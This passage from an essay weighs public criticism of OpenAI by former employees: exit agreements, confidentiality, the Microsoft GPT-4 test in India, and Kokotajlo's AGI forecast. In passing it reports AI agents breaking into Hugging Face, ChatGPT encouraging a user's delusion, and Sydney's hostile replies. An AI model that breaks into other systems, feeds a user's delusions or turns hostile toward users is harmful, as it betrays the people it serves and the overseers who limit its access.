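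She also liked a way around confidentiality that she credited to Paul Christiano. A lab would publish important statements, such as a promise to pause development at some level of capability until it had a particular safeguard, and employees could anonymously attach public corrections. They could then use inside knowledge to criticize the lab without resigning. This would work only if the lab agreed to display corrections that embarrassed it.

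### Neutrality and new jobs

Some former employees, such as Barnes at METR, have reason to stay neutral. METR tests the labs' models and needs their cooperation, so a public quarrel with OpenAI could have made it lose both access and its reputation for fairness. But wanting to seem independent can also lead people to speak, and it was one of Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI.

There is less evidence that a job at a rival keeps people quiet. Leike criticised OpenAI and joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Todor Markov was already working at Anthropic when he accused Altman of lying to employees. A new job at a competitor makes criticism easier to dismiss, but this does not seem to have deterred either man.

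### Dario and Daniela Amodei

The Amodeis, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, are the most extreme case. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* for the claim that they had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They aren't among the 22 critics because they said this only to people around them.

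Dario Amodei's complaints long predated the book. In September 2026 *The Atlantic* published an account by Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people. 龙 writes in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of the account, that Amodei emailed OpenAI's leaders in December 2017 to object to a fundraising idea called the "Countries Plan". Five people told Roose that the plan was to auction rights to future AGI among governments. Amodei thought it would speed up an arms race. OpenAI said it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

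Amodei later kept a record of times when he believed Altman had misled him. In one case he asked for the list of customers approved for early access to GPT-3 and received one, but said he then found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. He wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to Tech Brew's summary of the April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation.

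Dario Amodei had something to say about OpenAI when he left in December 2020, but a contract may have kept him from saying it. 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, reports that the two sides discussed whether they could criticize each other publicly, in talks that the departing group code-named "The Divorce". Kelsey Piper thought Anthropic leaders' non-disparagement agreements were probably mutual, in which case OpenAI's May 2024 releases wouldn't have covered them. Amodei also had a company to build, and any attack on OpenAI would have looked like marketing. To Vima described how the feud had become public by early 2026, after the two companies took opposite sides over military uses of AI.

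### Which causes mattered most

Legal advice probably caused the least delay. None of the critics in the table has reported waiting for a lawyer. Barnes took legal advice, but she had never thought her agreement covered reasonable criticism. Hilton said remaining "legal ambiguity" was one reason few people had announced their release.

Confidentiality is a poor explanation of timing, though it may well be the strongest restraint overall, as Barnes thought. Saunders had the same duty of confidentiality in April 2024, when he was silent, as in June, when he spoke. Confidentiality mostly explains what critics left out. For people with a lot of unsold equity, the exit agreement and the threat behind it explain the timing better, as Hilton and Saunders both said. Fear of informal retaliation is the next best explanation, though the evidence for it is mostly people's descriptions of what they feared.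 The wish to stay neutral probably did more to keep people permanently silent than to delay them, so it hardly shows up in a table of critics.

### Before and after 23 May 2024

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI began releasing people from the agreements, and Jason Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused, in a statement carried by Bloomberg. If the agreements were the main obstacle, criticism should have risen after that date, and at first sight it did. All but three of the 22 critics (Kokotajlo, Leike and Krueger) first spoke after that date.

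Most of those 19, however, are weak evidence. Eleven first appeared in the court brief or *Not for Private Gain* in April 2025, to object to a restructuring plan that OpenAI had published only the previous December. Balaji, Brundage and Adler still worked at OpenAI when it withdrew the old exit terms in May 2024, so those terms had not been delaying them from speaking as former employees, though the withdrawal may have made it easier for them to speak later.

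That leaves five people, Hilton, Aschenbrenner, Saunders, Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright, who all spoke in the two weeks after the first releases. In the two weeks before, only Leike, Krueger and perhaps Kokotajlo spoke for the first time. But Saunders, Ziegler and Wainwright signed the same letter, so the five represent three separate events: Hilton's thread, Aschenbrenner's interview and the letter.

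Also that month, Leike and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and Vox's reporting turned the exit agreements into a scandal. AIWI traces the letter to a public statement, apparently Kokotajlo's, that got the signatories talking to each other. If that is right, they might have published something that summer even without the releases.

The best evidence that the releases mattered is the difference between former employees who had signed the agreements and those who hadn't. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and Krueger wasn't subject to the agreement, and both spoke before 23 May. So did Geoffrey Irving, who also hadn't signed. During the 2023 board crisis he posted a thread that one commenter took as proof that he was willing to disparage OpenAI, and a looser count would include him as a 23rd critic. Hilton and Saunders had signed, and neither criticised the company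 publicly until the releases began. One would expect this pattern if the agreements deterred criticism, but it rests on very few people.

By 2026, departing employees commonly spoke out as soon as they resigned. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on his last day that February, and the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig spoke out the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't say which actions he meant.

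## What the criticism revealed and how much has been confirmed

Unlike Mrinank Sharma, many earlier critics made claims that outsiders could check. By late 2026, documents, company statements or several witnesses had supported about half of their main claims. Most of the supported claims concern contracts, promises and control of the company rather than how models behaved.

### The main claims

The table puts the best-supported claims first.

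| Claim | Made by | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened vested equity to obtain a lifelong ban on criticism | Kokotajlo | Exit papers, Altman's apology | Shown by documents and admitted |
| OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control | Signatories of the 2025 brief | OpenAI's December 2024 plan | Shown by documents |
| Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Hinton, Turner | Old and new versions of its principles | Shown by documents |
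| ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusion for three weeks | Adler | Full transcript | Shown by documents |
| Anthropic used secret non-disparagement agreements | Nanda | Replies from one of its founders | Largely admitted |
| Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it | Kokotajlo | Campbell's sworn testimony, Microsoft's reported reversal | Supported by witnesses |
| The Superalignment team was short of compute | Leike | Anonymous sources in two investigations | Supported by witnesses |
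| OpenAI told recruits that nonprofit control was essential | Signatories of the 2025 brief | Their recollections, Altman's Senate testimony | Supported by witnesses |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders | His sworn testimony | One witness |
| OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner because of his security memo | Aschenbrenner | His own account | Disputed |
| Altman lied to staff about the equity clause | Markov | Altman's signatures | Disputed |
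| Training ChatGPT on copyrighted text was illegal | Balaji | No ruling yet | Disputed |
| Safety came second to products | Leike | Similar complaints from colleagues | Judgement |
| OpenAI was not ready for AGI | Brundage | His experience as an adviser | Judgement |
| AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2027 | Kokotajlo | His reading of AI progress | Forecast |

The evidence on compute has become stronger since Leike resigned. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes *The New Yorker*'s report that Leike complained to Mira Murati about the missing computing power, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the report is accurate, a senior executive privately conceded more than OpenAI has in public. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes.

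Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long compilation called *The OpenAI Files*. Nolan noted that the media had already reported much of its content. The compilation is useful for finding claims, but a claim that appears both there and in an earlier news story may still come from only one witness.

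### GPT-4 in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo gave *The New York Times* an example of a failed safety check. By his account, which NZ Herald republished, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft didn't get approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body that was supposed to review new models first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider release.

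Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Platformer pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and found the group's charges thin, which was fair given what the public knew at the time.

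There was already some public evidence of a strange chatbot in India. Fortune (2023) had described a post of 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's support forum, in which a user named Deepa Gupta shared disturbing replies from a chatbot called Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". The magazine couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled what other users saw the following February. The post doesn't show which model produced them.

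In a 2023 document, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had established the safety board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review several models, including GPT-4. A review process therefore existed when the tests in India took place, but this document, too, leaves open whether GPT-4 was tested there before it was reviewed.

*The New Yorker* published more accounts from insiders in April 2026. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, an employee stopped the OpenAI director Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the incident "just was kind of completely ignored". The magazine called the model an early version of ChatGPT, which leaves some doubt about whether it was GPT-4.

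Microsoft later changed its answer and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam is a regional outlet and doesn't quote the confirmation, so its report is weaker evidence than a published statement by Microsoft.

Rosie Campbell told the court in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She had joined OpenAI in 2021, so she was working there when it happened. Campbell, Hilton and Kokotajlo all signed the 2025 court brief and may have heard the story from the same colleagues. That makes Microsoft's reversal important, since the company had no reason to help them.

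This is strong evidence that Kokotajlo was right about the missing review. It is less clear how much OpenAI was to blame. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. Those two claims are hard to reconcile. Altman's silence at the board meeting would be a serious failing only if he already knew about the deployment. Windows Central also reports that Altman attended a meeting where he did not share the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

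TechCrunch reported Campbell's view that the model posed no huge risk. That view fits what happened after GPT-4's public release, when millions of people used it without a catastrophe. But skipping the review may still have had consequences. If Gupta's post was genuine, Microsoft had a warning about Sydney's hostile replies months before they embarrassed the company worldwide. Semafor reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing the chatbot. Either that assessment missed the behaviour or Microsoft didn't consider it a reason to wait.

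This episode is separate from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't show that OpenAI later released that model without a review.

### Facts about models and opinions about people

Eight of the fifteen claims in the table have support from documents, a company's admission or several witnesses. Of these, only Adler's is about how a model behaved. The claims about India and compute concern precautions around the models, and the other five concern contracts, corporate control or broken promises.

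OpenAI's former employees revealed little evidence that its models were dangerous in 2024. Even complaints about testing were usually about the process. Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed GPT-4o's safety evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The employees expected the model to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI was treating its new policy on severe risks as an afterthought.

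Confidentiality explains some of the shortage of public evidence about dangerous behaviour, so the shortage doesn't show that the labs had found none. But the shortage also gives outsiders no reason to assume that the critics were keeping terrible secrets. According to *OpenAI #8*, Neel Nanda said when he signed the "right to warn" letter that there was nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employer. He wanted staff to have the right in case they needed it.

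The models of 2024 were also much less capable than today's, so the critics were mostly describing habits they feared would matter later. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes that fear look more reasonable but doesn't prove that earlier shortcuts caused the break-in.

Claims about Altman's character are harder to assess than claims about procedures. Helen Toner said he had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given directors "inaccurate information" about safety processes, according to Transformer. Corporate records can show who owned the fund, but finding out whether Altman deliberately hid his ownership requires evidence about what he told the directors and what he thought they knew.

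Memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei describe what *The New Yorker* called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The magazine found no single piece of conclusive evidence in either collection. Many small incidents can reveal a pattern that no single one would prove, but only if they come from separate sources. Sutskever got most of his screenshots from Murati, so her complaints and his memo overlap. Amodei's notes are better evidence that the distrust of Altman didn't begin with Murati, because Amodei had left OpenAI almost three years before Sutskever wrote his memo.

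### How far to trust former employees

OpenAI has repeatedly pointed out that some of its critics work for competitors. Leike, Saunders, Ziegler and Markov all went to Anthropic, which benefits if customers and recruits think OpenAI is careless. That is a good reason to discount their opinions of OpenAI's culture when nobody else shares them. This conflict of interest matters much less for the exit agreements, which anyone can read. Leike made his complaints before he joined Anthropic, though he may already have known he was going there.

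Critics who still hold equity in a lab usually have a financial reason to stay quiet. Markov told Goldman that he stood to lose money if Musk won. According to *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner said he refused to sign OpenAI's exit documents, although the company had offered him equity worth nearly $1 million if he did. People who give up money to make a claim probably believe it, but they can still be wrong.

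Some critics were already worried about AI when they joined OpenAI. NZ Herald noted that several had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has become concerned with preventing AI catastrophes. The movement's opponents accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. Someone with these beliefs may see an ordinary product launch as reckless. But Kokotajlo had expected AGI around 2050 in his previous job and changed his estimate to an earlier date after seeing how quickly AI was improving, so he was at least willing to change his mind. His beliefs also don't affect whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 before the tests in India.

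Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, sometimes within weeks. Hilton warned in June 2024 that OpenAI's contracts had put at risk the vested equity of anyone it dismissed for breaching confidentiality, but he added that the company had recently withdrawn the clause and deserved credit for doing so. Saunders's account of weak access controls stops in February 2024. Older knowledge was useful to the signatories of the 2025 brief because they wanted to show what OpenAI had promised its staff years before.

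The hardest objection to answer is that unhappy people are more likely to speak out. If 3% of former employees criticise OpenAI, their views can't be taken as those of the other 97%. This is a serious problem for a broad claim such as Leike's about safety culture, but it hardly matters for a claim about one event, which a single employee can prove with a genuine document.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of AGI by 2027

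In June 2024, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%. The NZ Herald defined AGI as a computer program that can do anything a human can, and took his forecast to mean within three years. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than a month away, or the end, a year later.

By that definition, AGI had not arrived by 5 December 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. In Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best language model tested on a simulated humanoid robot succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts.

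Yet AI has advanced enough that his forecast looks much less extreme than it did in 2024. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Few people who thought in 2024 that AGI was decades away would have expected that so soon.

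Forecasters still disagree about how near AGI is. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is close to his original estimate, but it comes from his own group. The group had also been less confident for a while before that update, when even the author who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best AI researchers before 2029.

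Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century. The poll preceded the autumn's results in mathematics. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

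The outcome at the deadline won't be enough to show whether 50% was a good estimate. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo will get 0.25 either way, while someone who put the chance at 10% will get 0.81 if AGI arrives in time and 0.01 if it doesn't. The outcome can show whether Kokotajlo did better than a particular sceptic, but judging his forecasting skill would take many more predictions.
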